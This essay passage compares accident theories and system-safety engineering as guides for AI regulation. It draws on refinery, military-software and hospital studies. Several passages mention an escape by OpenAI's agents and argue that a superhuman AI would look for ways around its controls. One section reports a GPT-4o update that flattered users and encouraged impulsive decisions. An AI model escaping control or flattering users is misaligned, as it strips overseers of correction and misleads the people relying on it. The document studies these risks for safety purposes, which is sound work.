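Reporting logs would be more useful, because they show how long the company took to respond and what it changed. The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. Forty reports in a year could mean that staff trust the system or that the company has a lot of problems, and none could mean that all is well or that staff are afraid to report. An inspector could learn more by borrowing the NRC's method and asking, after an incident such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, who had noticed warning signs, whether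 they had reported them and what happened next.

Surveys are less reliable if the company writes the questions and collects the answers. In a safety team of eight people, an anonymous reply may also be easy to trace. An outside body could reduce both problems by asking staff at every signatory the same questions and publishing results only for larger groups. Even then, a bad result would be more informative than a good one, because frightened staff have a good reason to say that everything is fine. The Boeing employees who reported undue pressure, for example, had little reason to exaggerate.

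An inspector could test incentives by checking the company's records, which should show what happened to the careers of the last few people who delayed a release or wrote an unwelcome risk assessment. There may be too few cases for statistics, but a pattern of missed promotions would be hard to explain away. Retaliation is the clearest test, because one proven case would count against the company however good its survey results were.

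### If culture did not prevent accidents

California's duties would still be mostly justified even if a good safety culture turned out not to make accidents less likely. The state would still need to know about dangerous incidents, and employees would still need protection when they reported them. The same applies to the EU code's indicators on reporting channels and retaliation.

Tone from the top and a survey of whether staff understand the framework would both be much harder to defend. The indicator on incentives relies on a narrower claim, that people judge risks less honestly when their pay or promotion depends on the answer. That could be true even if the broader claim about culture were false.

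*Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as "a permitting frame", which can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one but does not perform the override itself. This gives regulators another, more modest reason to care about culture, because it affects whether people speak up and refuse to proceed. That would matter even for a law like California's, since a right to report does little if people are afraid to use it.

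The EU drafters could also appeal to the precautionary principle, which they endorse for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Promoting a healthy risk culture is less of a burden than delaying a model, so they might reasonably ask for it before the evidence is available. But the request could end up producing mostly paperwork. Ashby and colleagues found that some financial firms were writing things down mainly to satisfy regulators, and time spent on culture statements would leave the AI Office less time to examine models.

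The drafters recommended regular reviews of the code, for example every two years. The AI Office could use these reviews to compare each signatory's survey results and reporting records with its later incidents. The comparison could show whether there were warning signs in the indicators at companies that later had incidents, but 5 to 15 companies are too few to establish whether culture prevents accidents.

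## The case that both theories are the wrong ones to borrow

The European code and the nuclear inspectors both look at how people behave inside an organisation, whereas system safety engineers start with the design of the system those people run. They treat accidents as failures of control over the whole system rather than of its parts. Many of them think normal accident theory and high-reliability research are both poor guides to preventing accidents, and some now say the same about much of AI safety.

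The best-known version of this criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) accepts Perrow's points that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, and that backup parts can fail together and encourage people to take risks, as the spare seals on *Challenger* did. But Leveson and her colleagues think Perrow was wrong to treat extra protection as the main way to make a system safer. Engineers can often remove a hazard instead, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one or by separating parts that do not need to interact. These changes add little complexity and may reduce it.

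Perrow would hardly have objected, since he wanted engineers to make dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues disagree with him mainly about what to classify. He put whole industries on his chart, but they say that risk depends on each design, and that two reactors need not be equally complex. Perrow himself conceded that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from its accident record, which would make his argument circular. But one of their counterexamples fails. They cite accidents at chemical plants against his view that manufacturing is simple, but he put chemical plants in the same cell as nuclear plants.

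Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres in the Berkeley studies were tightly coupled, because both have plenty of slack. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If so, these organisations may have been safe because they were loosely coupled, which would fit Perrow's theory.

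The carrier sailor who can halt flights also has an easier decision than it seems, because calling off a landing nearly always leaves the aircraft safe. At a busy airport, though, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has caused near misses. An AI company that lets any engineer stop an agent should therefore check what could happen if a job is left half-finished.

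### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues' main complaint is that high-reliability research confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. A system is safe if it does not cause losses that people find unacceptable. In *Safety-III*, an essay on healthcare, Leveson points out that firing a well-made gun in an empty desert is both reliable and safe. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping centre is just as reliable, but it is unsafe.

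NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe system. As the lander unfolded its legs during descent, sensors produced false signals, as engineers expected. But the landing software's developers were following instructions that treated those signals as touchdown. According to the investigators, the software shut off the engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs, engines and software all met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

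More reliable parts would not have prevented the lander's crash. If a spacecraft has 100 parts and each has an independent 99.99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 99%. Making every part perfect would remove only the 1% chance that at least one fails.

AI systems can cause harm in the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

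Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP, with a companion method for finding hazards called STPA. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the system as levels, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, in which each level controls the one below and gets information back from it. Next they look for actions that would be dangerous at the wrong moment, and ask how each could happen. For the lander, one such action is shutting off the engines in mid-air. An analyst who listed it would have to ask how the software could detect that the lander had touched down.

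The method also ranks remedies. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube for liquid food to one meant for drugs or oxygen. Leveson would rather give each kind of tube a connector that fits nothing else than rely on a policy requiring staff to be careful. The equivalent for an AI agent that only needs to read files would be to give it no way to delete them.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

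In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report. A week later, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) replied that the report defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which makes safety a property of the model. The experts had found that no method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe, an AI systems researcher at Delft University of Technology, sees this as a finding about reliability, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

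A model's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Someone can use an accurate face-recognition system to persecute a minority. Airlines can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but only because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Where nothing else can catch a model's errors, safety depends mostly on its reliability.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, which is more than this argument supports. If only whole systems can be safe, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, like an electric motor, and some systems that contain it may be safe. Dobbe's argument about complexity is better. Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patching faults with more software, until nobody fully understands what the program should do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme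 case and suggests building simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

This limits what companies can promise in their frameworks. A developer's tests may show that a model is too dangerous to release, but they cannot show that a hospital using it will be safe.

### Known hazards and hypothetical ones

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, calls it a misconception that disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Usually, it says, people knew about the hazard and the organisation did not act. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

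If most AI accidents follow ignored warnings, normal accident theory will explain few of them. However, investigators who look for ignored warnings after a disaster will usually find some. If a bank's staff raise 200 worries a year, one of them will probably fit whatever goes wrong. To show that managers should have acted on it, investigators would have to compare it with the worries about things that never went wrong.

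Kroll and colleagues still draw on both older theories, citing Roberts's research and also citing Perrow for the idea that failure is normal behaviour for a system. They explain that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have prevented it. That is close to Perrow's view, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that people mostly knew about the hazards. Their account of Chernobyl, in which investigators found no departure from procedure, also conflicts with the errors and violations that Brundage and colleagues report.

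Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson on whether extra safeguards help or merely add complexity. They argue that a new control is worth having if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended extra layers without any such rule. But the rule requires a usable model of the system, and an AI's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a written design. Kroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether STAMP works for such systems.

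Kroll and colleagues also borrow a warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey, that engineers tend to treat culture "like an operating system to be installed". For example, appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether managers have agreed beforehand to act on an objection.

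Companies that run large online services already do something like this. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, which is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month if the target is 99.9% availability. Once a service has used up its allowance, the company delays new features. Executives can overrule the engineers, but a formal review follows. An AI company could set a similar allowance for safety incidents, but it would have less reason to stick to the limit, because downtime hurts the company itself, while many AI accidents would mainly hurt other people.

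Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that do not yet exist, because they think it distracts people from how risks arise in real systems. People who worry about losing control of AI have a good reply. Analysts using the method choose which losses to prevent, and they can include the loss of a developer's ability to shut down its own model. Leveson also wants engineers to study hazards from the earliest stage of a design, so an invention that does not yet exist is a proper subject for analysis. And since OpenAI's agents escaped, loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical.

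Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superhuman AI with its own goals, unlike a valve or other ordinary component, would look for ways around its controls. An analysis that treated it as an ordinary component would miss the main danger. Kroll and colleagues could answer that a different test environment or scoring rule might have prevented the escape at OpenAI. Knowing that would help engineers prevent another escape, but it doesn't justify leaving loss of control out of the analysis.

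### Old words with looser meanings

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it requires. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, and they are mainly concerned with military uses.

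They begin with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Engineers in other industries work to similar numbers. Under the strictest of four standard grades, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

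A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold of this kind, for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the threshold, so the company both chooses the threshold and decides whether it has met it. Developers also claim that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too, from staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, as in cybersecurity, to, usually, probing a model for harmful answers.

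These changes could mislead a military officer who takes "safety case" to mean that a system meets defence standards. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing on why the changes happened. They blame both the supposed arms race with China and fears of existential risk. An arms race gives governments a reason to hurry, but fear of extinction has led Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI to demand the opposite. That fear therefore favours speed only if people also believe that the more careful side has to win.

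Khlaaf and Myers West also differ from Leveson in wanting thresholds precise enough to verify. Leveson gives probabilities little weight and calls their accuracy controversial for complex systems. The Mars lander's engineers could have calculated a tiny chance of component failure and still lost the spacecraft. A legislature could set a limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but if nobody can estimate that chance, no developer could prove that its model complied.

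### Whether system safety has better evidence

Leveson says the systems approach has reduced accidents significantly, especially in aviation, and that industries with few accidents use system safety engineering. But airlines also gained better engines and navigation over the same decades. Picking out safe industries and crediting their methods is also the mistake Leveson and colleagues found in high-reliability research. Leveson adds that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" were involved in some of the worst recent accidents, citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. We can't conclude much from these accidents without knowing how many other organisations followed the same principles and had no disaster.

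The evidence that the method finds hazards is better. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They compared STPA with two older techniques: working backwards from an accident to the events that could combine to cause it, and going through the parts to consider how each might fail. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer, and the students found it no harder to use. The experiment could not show whether a system built to meet the longer list of requirements would have fewer accidents.

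Leveson and colleagues also modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the model, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work. It also made the design much less safe. Attention to safety early on saved time and money. These results will appeal to anyone who wants AI companies to slow down, but they come from a simulation and depend on the assumptions the researchers chose.

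Much of the field's advice has never been tested. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers from a system safety conference and found a few observational studies with strong evaluation and a large body of guidance that nobody had evaluated. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) still described safety science as "stagnating due to a lack of empirical progress". Researchers have also paid little explicit attention to how hazard analyses are checked, according to *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis that proposes a way of validating STPA. A company could therefore finish a hazard analysis without knowing how much it had missed.

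Better evidence would take a long time to gather because serious accidents are rare. If companies using STPA had five accidents and a similar group without it had ten, chance could easily explain the difference.

The arguments for system safety are better than those for the theories its proponents criticise, and there is some evidence that it finds more hazards, but it has not been shown to prevent more accidents. A developer could still reasonably prefer it, because some of its remedies can be justified without accident statistics, such as preventing an agent from deleting files by giving it no means of doing so.

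### Restraint for some uses

Leveson and colleagues think risk depends on a technology's design and how people use it, so they do not judge whole technologies. To show that safety always competes with other goals, they point out that the surest way to stop a chemical plant from poisoning its neighbours is not to build it. For AI, their approach would mean judging each use separately. A power company following Dobbe's advice might refuse to let a general-purpose model control its grid but still let staff use the same model to draft emails.

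System safety analysis is closer to managed deployment than to restraint, but it begins with the losses that people want to avoid. It may lead them to conclude that they need a simpler model or no AI at all. Under a company framework, by contrast, developers usually take a new model as given and decide which safeguards it needs.

The approach is harder to apply to the release of a frontier model, because nobody can list all the systems that will contain it. Automated AI research, which most worries the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, is in some ways easier, because it would happen inside a few companies, where analysts could at least list the staff, computers and controls.

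Developers might still be unable to show that the research was safe, and the outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that military AI must meet established risk thresholds, as other defence systems do. If regulators applied the same rule to automated AI research, developers who could not show that they met the threshold would have to stop the research. If regulators let the work continue until someone showed that it was dangerous, the same analysis would lead to managed deployment.

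## Do complexity and tight coupling predict AI accidents?

Regulators need to know which AI systems are most likely to have serious accidents. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, and Maas says AI has both. The argument that accidents are inevitable depends on this prediction being right, but nobody has tested it for AI, and few people have tested it for anything else. The best evidence comes from American oil refineries.

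### Hopkins's objections

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes the best-known objections in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). He argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its terms are too vague to identify which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also says that later attempts to extend it have replaced it, and that the theory is of little use for policy.

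Perrow's encyclopedia entry, written about two years later, does not mention Hopkins but is relevant to most of these points. Perrow agrees that system accidents are rare, and he adds the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to the list of famous disasters that do not qualify as system accidents. He thinks the rare cases still matter because trying harder will not prevent them. That is a fair answer, but it leaves researchers with few cases on which to test the theory.

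Perrow lists eight signs of complexity, such as feedback loops and indirect information, and six of tight coupling, such as little slack and only one way to reach the goal. He does not say how many signs a system needs to count as complex or tightly coupled, or which signs matter most.

Hopkins's point about replacement concerns additions to normal accident theory like those of Sagan, who blames accidents partly on groups protecting their own interests. Perrow welcomes these additions as further reasons why accidents are inevitable. But managers can change who gets promoted or who investigates an accident, so the technology alone does not make accidents with those causes inevitable.

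In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), his best reply on policy, Perrow recommends splitting systems into units joined by monitored links and designing in safety measures from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Most of all, he wants outsiders to have a larger role in investigating accidents. An AI company could use all of this advice. Perrow's view of nuclear power was less settled than his theory. At 81 he told *IEEE Spectrum* that engineers could make reactors safer than he had thought, and that global warming now worried him more. But after Fukushima he again argued for abandoning reactors.

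### Whether Three Mile Island qualifies

In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) challenges the theory's main example. He argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow wanted to stop people blaming the operators, and Hopkins points out that his own explanation does that just as well.

Hopkins's side sees the 1977 incident at another plant, where operators had also cut back the cooling water, as a warning that should have reached the plant in Pennsylvania. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defends Perrow's side. Every complex plant produces a steady stream of stuck valves and obscured lights, and Downer argues that nothing distinguishes the important ones until after the accident. This argument is more convincing for a single stuck valve than for an incident in which operators had made the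 same dangerous decision.

Perrow counts something as a normal accident only if everyone tried hard to be safe, yet his entry says that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island "did not appear to have tried very hard". He thought an accident would have happened eventually even if they had, which may be true, but we can't infer it from the accident at Three Mile Island.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) blames the Three Mile Island accident on years of improvised workarounds at the plant, and presents this explanation as a complement to Perrow's. So one accident now supports three theories with different remedies. More study of that accident is unlikely to decide between them, but comparing many plants might.

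### Seventy refineries

Frederick Wolf made that comparison. An early report of the work, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), says there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984.

Wolf treated each refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes meet or staff control the flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which represents the largest number of states the refinery could be in. This number grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

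Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He linked coupling to the resources available to a refinery, and found that those resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances (p = .01). Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes Wolf's overall finding that refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more releases, fires and explosions.

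An earlier paper by Wolf and a colleague, which Perrow cited, does support his theory, but "validated" is too strong. Many of the releases may each have come from a single corroded pipe, which Perrow would call a component failure. A refinery with more units also has more places to leak, so a fair test has to separate complexity from size. Wolf concluded that coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the refining process. If so, a larger budget could loosen the coupling, which fits Hopkins's view at least as well as Perrow's.

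The index does not carry over to AI either, because it depends on knowledge of how refineries work. Sammarco tried a more general method for computer systems, which maps how each output depends on the inputs and counts features such as the number of independent paths. Staff at an American workplace safety institute then used a simpler and a more complex version of simulated office lighting controls. In one scenario, the median predictability rating was 4.38 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the more complex one. Perrow's theory depends on complexity confusing people in this way, but Sammarco measured opinions, not accidents. A similar map could show which AI agents can change one another's work, but a useful map of what happens inside the model would be much harder to draw.

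### Why "eventually" is hard to refute

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. A system that has run for a long time without a normal accident could still have one, and whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Silvast and Kelman still want designers to take the theory seriously.

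The millennium bug shows how a coupling rating can change after the event. Many people had feared that computers would fail together when the date reached 2000. The failures that did occur stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though he also credited earlier repairs. But if people lower the coupling rating because little went wrong, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

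Williams and Yampolskiy repeat Perrow's claim that normal accidents are inevitable, which no finite record can refute. They also write that giving AI components a broader role leads to more normal accidents, which is easier to test because accidents can be counted. Perrow himself once came close to predicting a rate, when he wrote that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". By 2019 air travel had more than doubled, yet fatal airline crashes had become less common. This hardly weakens his theory, though, because he expected most of those crashes to be preventable.

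When failures are rare, even their rate is hard to estimate. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 years of reactor operation. With about 400 reactors running, that is roughly one per decade, yet there is still about a one in three chance of a decade with none. The two researchers had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list of accidents.

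Counting accidents can still show that experts were wrong. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the nuclear losses that safety analysts calculated with those on record, per plant per year. The analysts calculated that losses above $1 billion would almost never occur, but in the records a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer, with no apparent upper limit. This gap fits Perrow's theory, but careless management could also produce it, and the comparison does not show whether the more complex reactors did worse.

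### Ding's military software accidents

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead in *Machine Failing* that accidents with military software often originate in how armed forces bought it years earlier. Under the usual "waterfall" process, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software in that order. Users have little say until the end, when changes cost too much.

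According to Ding, Perrow's theory predicts that investigators will find new and unexpected interactions, while high-reliability research predicts that they will find operators who lacked the training or organisation to cope. Ding instead expects them to find a predictable fault that the development process left in place. The strongest evidence for Ding's view would be a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better operator training could not have fixed.

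Three of the four cases are accidents. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings during a battle. An engineer at the contractor, who had used similar systems in Vietnam, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some good reasons for opposing it, including the risk of overloading the screen.

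Perrow's theory also fits part of this case. Aegis may have given the airliner a new tracking number and attached its old one to a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have been told about the descending Navy plane. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and added an alert.

The 2003 Patriot shootings are similarly mixed. The false missile tracks behind the F/A-18 shooting look like an unexpected interaction, but they played no part in the loss of the Tornado. The system's trouble with recognising friendly aircraft was well known from exercises. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. In backup mode, the ship's touch-screen controls let several stations take over the steering, which confused the crew. The Navy's human-factors specialists had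 no part in modernising the system. The captain routinely used backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. This workaround removed built-in safeguards, although high-reliability researchers tend to value operators who work around the official procedure.

The fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from its in-house developer, Kessel Run, which builds tools in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, Kessel Run fixed it within 12 hours.

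Ding concludes that development choices were central to how software contributed to each accident. These choices can also make a system complex and tightly coupled, or prevent a crew from running it reliably, so Ding adds an earlier cause without ruling out normal accident theory or high-reliability theory.

Like Kroll and colleagues, Ding may be picking out warnings with hindsight. This is less of a concern for the *Vincennes*, because government auditors had finished their interviews about unrealistic weapons testing, including tests of Aegis, months before the shooting. However, their report criticised the tests, not the missing indicator. The choice of cases is a bigger limitation, because all four are American and Ding does not examine waterfall projects that never had an accident. Perrow complained of this omission in accident investigations generally.

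Ding thinks these lessons carry over to military AI, because it will also be software. They apply less directly to frontier developers, who already release models in quick succession and collect feedback from huge numbers of users. An army or hospital that buys a finished model is closer to Ding's sailors, because it has little influence over how the developer trains the model. User feedback can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025.

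### A flattering chatbot on Perrow's chart

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its public explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

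Several changes that looked harmless combined badly, which is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. But the incident was not clearly a system accident, because researchers had written about flattery in language models for years and the testers had noticed that something seemed wrong. Hopkins could call it a failure to act on information, and Ding could call it a predictable fault that the development process missed.

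Coupling is harder to judge. The update reached a vast number of people within days, with no local operator between the model and its users, which suggests tight coupling. But OpenAI had a ready substitute in the previous version and could restore it in about a day, which suggests loose coupling. Perrow judged coupling by delay, slack and substitutes, and weighed the number of possible victims separately, as catastrophic potential. By his criteria, the update belongs with universities, as complex but fairly loosely coupled. Restoring the old model would not, however, undo a decision someone had already made on bad medical advice.

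### A group of agents without review

Suppose a company lets a thousand copies of one model maintain its software. Each agent can change shared code and give tasks to the others, and the changes go live before a person reviews them. Most readers would call this system complex because the agents affect one another's work, form feedback loops and share the same flaws. But careful readers could still disagree about how tightly coupled it is.

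| Perrow's sign | A case for tight coupling | A case for loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Changes go live within seconds. | Staff can pause every agent at once. |
| Substitutes | A replacement copy has the same flaws. | Any agent can take over another's task. |
| Methods | Each agent builds on the last one's mistakes. | Agents can find many routes to a goal. |
| Slack | Backups exist only where someone planned them. | The company can restore earlier code. |

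The system's boundary also matters. Restoring an earlier version may end the accident if the system is only the company's own code, but it will not if the system includes customers who have already received faulty payments.

One way to settle the disagreement is to call coupling tight if a fault usually spreads beyond easy repair before a person notices and stops it. If a bad change reaches a hundred other programs in ten minutes and staff take two hours to notice, the system is tightly coupled even though it has a pause button. This rule seems sensible, but it could also classify the GPT-4o update as tightly coupled, because the update had reached users before OpenAI withdrew it. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the accident can therefore classify the same event as tightly or loosely coupled.

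### A test the theory could fail

Researchers should write the rules for scoring complexity and coupling first, and the people who apply them should not know which systems have had accidents. Two people should score each system separately. If they agree on 80 systems out of 100, but would have agreed on 50 by chance, they have achieved 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, an agreement score of 0.6. If the agreement score were close to zero, there would be no point in testing whether complexity and coupling predict accidents.

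They would also need to know how many tasks each system had run. A developer with 30 incidents in 60 million agent tasks has a rate of 0.5 per million. One with 10 incidents in 5 million tasks has a rate of 2 per million, four times as high, although a list of incidents would make it look safer. Developers would have to report their total number of tasks along with their incidents, and use the same definition of an incident.

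Even with good data, it would be hard to separate the effects of complexity from those of novelty, because the most complex AI systems are often also the newest. Downer describes "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers' well-founded beliefs turn out to be false. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, although the plane's designers had good reason to expect any tear to stop at a small panel. Downer thinks such accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems and tend to recur, whereas normal accidents rarely do. If the same failure kept appearing at different AI companies, novelty would be a better explanation than coupling.

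AI developers can run the same system thousands of times in a closed environment and change one property at a time, which nobody could do with reactors. They could give identical tasks to four sets of agents, one for each combination of shared or separate workspaces and a pause for review or no pause. People who did not know which set a failure came from would then decide whether it was a single fault or an unexpected combination of faults.

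Suppose 2 runs in 1,000 go seriously wrong when agents work separately with a review pause. Sharing a workspace alone raises this to 4, and removing the pause alone raises it to 6. If the two effects multiply, agents with a shared workspace and no pause should fail 12 times in 1,000. Perrow's theory gives special importance to the combination, so its defenders should predict a higher figure and say in advance how much higher. With 1,000 runs per condition, chance could easily produce 17 failures instead of 12. With 10,000 runs, the multiplied effects would give about 120 failures, and 200 would be hard to attribute to chance.

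Such an experiment would show whether complexity and tight coupling make AI accidents more common, and how much a pause for review reduces them. It would mostly produce small failures, though, and could not show how often one grows into a catastrophe.

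## Do high-reliability practices and safety culture prevent accidents, and can an AI company adopt them?

Even if complexity and tight coupling make accidents more common, a well-run organisation might still keep them rare. The case for managed deployment depends on this claim more than on any other. Researchers have tested parts of it in hospitals, nuclear plants and chemical works. Some of the recommended practices are associated with fewer small accidents, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they prevent catastrophes.

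### The trouble with studying only successes

Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research starts with organisations that the researchers already think are, or should be, reliable. Such research therefore cannot show that particular habits prevent accidents.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a disaster every year, whatever they do. After thirty years, about 740 of them will have had none. If four in five organisations hold daily safety briefings, about four in five of those 740 will too. A researcher who visits three of the 740 will probably see briefings at most of them, and may conclude that briefings prevent disasters. Visiting some of the other 260 would correct the mistake, because briefings are about as common there.

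Ample resources could also explain both the habits and the good record. The US Navy has enough people to keep a dozen listening while a crew prepares for one landing. An organisation with that many people to spare can probably also afford good equipment and thorough maintenance, which might keep it safe without the listeners. Leveson and colleagues suspect something similar when they say that carriers and air traffic control centres have plenty of slack.

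Hospitals allow a better test because they adopt the habits on purpose, at a known date, and harm people often enough for researchers to count the cases.

### Hospitals that adopted the principles

In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) urged hospitals to learn from commercial aviation and nuclear power. They worked at the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and thought no hospital had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout, though some had started trying. In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large national hospital system, began to introduce the five high-reliability principles and asked its own reviewers to assess the evidence.

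The reviewers at the VA Evidence Synthesis Program found seven studies of the effects, mostly at children's hospitals. The four most thorough programmes typically trained staff to prevent errors, trained leaders, appointed colleagues as safety coaches and held short safety meetings. Their main measure was the number of serious safety events, in which a departure from good practice seriously harms a patient.

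| Programme | Time since it began | Fall in serious safety events |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Children's Hospital Association (eight hospitals) | 2 years | 55% |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 2 years | 83% |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 4 years | 67% |
| Genesis Health System | 9 years | 100% |

These are large improvements, but the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. None of the studies compared the hospitals over the same period with others that had not adopted the principles. Many hospitals were introducing electronic records in those years, which can prevent errors by making a patient's history easier to find. Doctors were also getting better at managing particular diseases. All four programmes used the same consultancy, and many of the hospitals were performing well before they began. A hospital may also start a programme after an unusually bad year, in which case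 the next year would probably be better even without it.

The results from Cincinnati also raise doubts about how the programmes worked. Staff there said the hospital had become better at learning and at giving feedback about errors. But they were no less likely to expect blame for mistakes, and they rated communication as less open than before. If a better culture had caused the 67% fall in serious events, their answers about blame and openness should have improved too. More specific measures, such as surgical checklists, may have caused much of the fall.

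Lyren, Brilli and Zieker (2017), in *Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety Collaborative Impact on Hospital-Acquired Harm*, studied a network of 33 children's hospitals. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days patients spent in hospital. However, the hospitals had volunteered and paid a fee to join, so they were probably keener to improve than most. They also followed detailed routines to prevent particular harms, such as infections from catheters. Researchers who later studied 99 hospitals in the network and adjusted for existing trends found improvements in only three of eight kinds of harm.

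Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, tested whether hospitals in one network harmed fewer patients if they had gone further in adopting high-reliability principles. Each of 25 hospitals rated itself on leadership, safety culture and its methods for improving care. Only the safety culture score had a significant link with harm, and the overall score did not. Each extra point for safety culture was associated with 37% lower odds of being in a higher-harm group.

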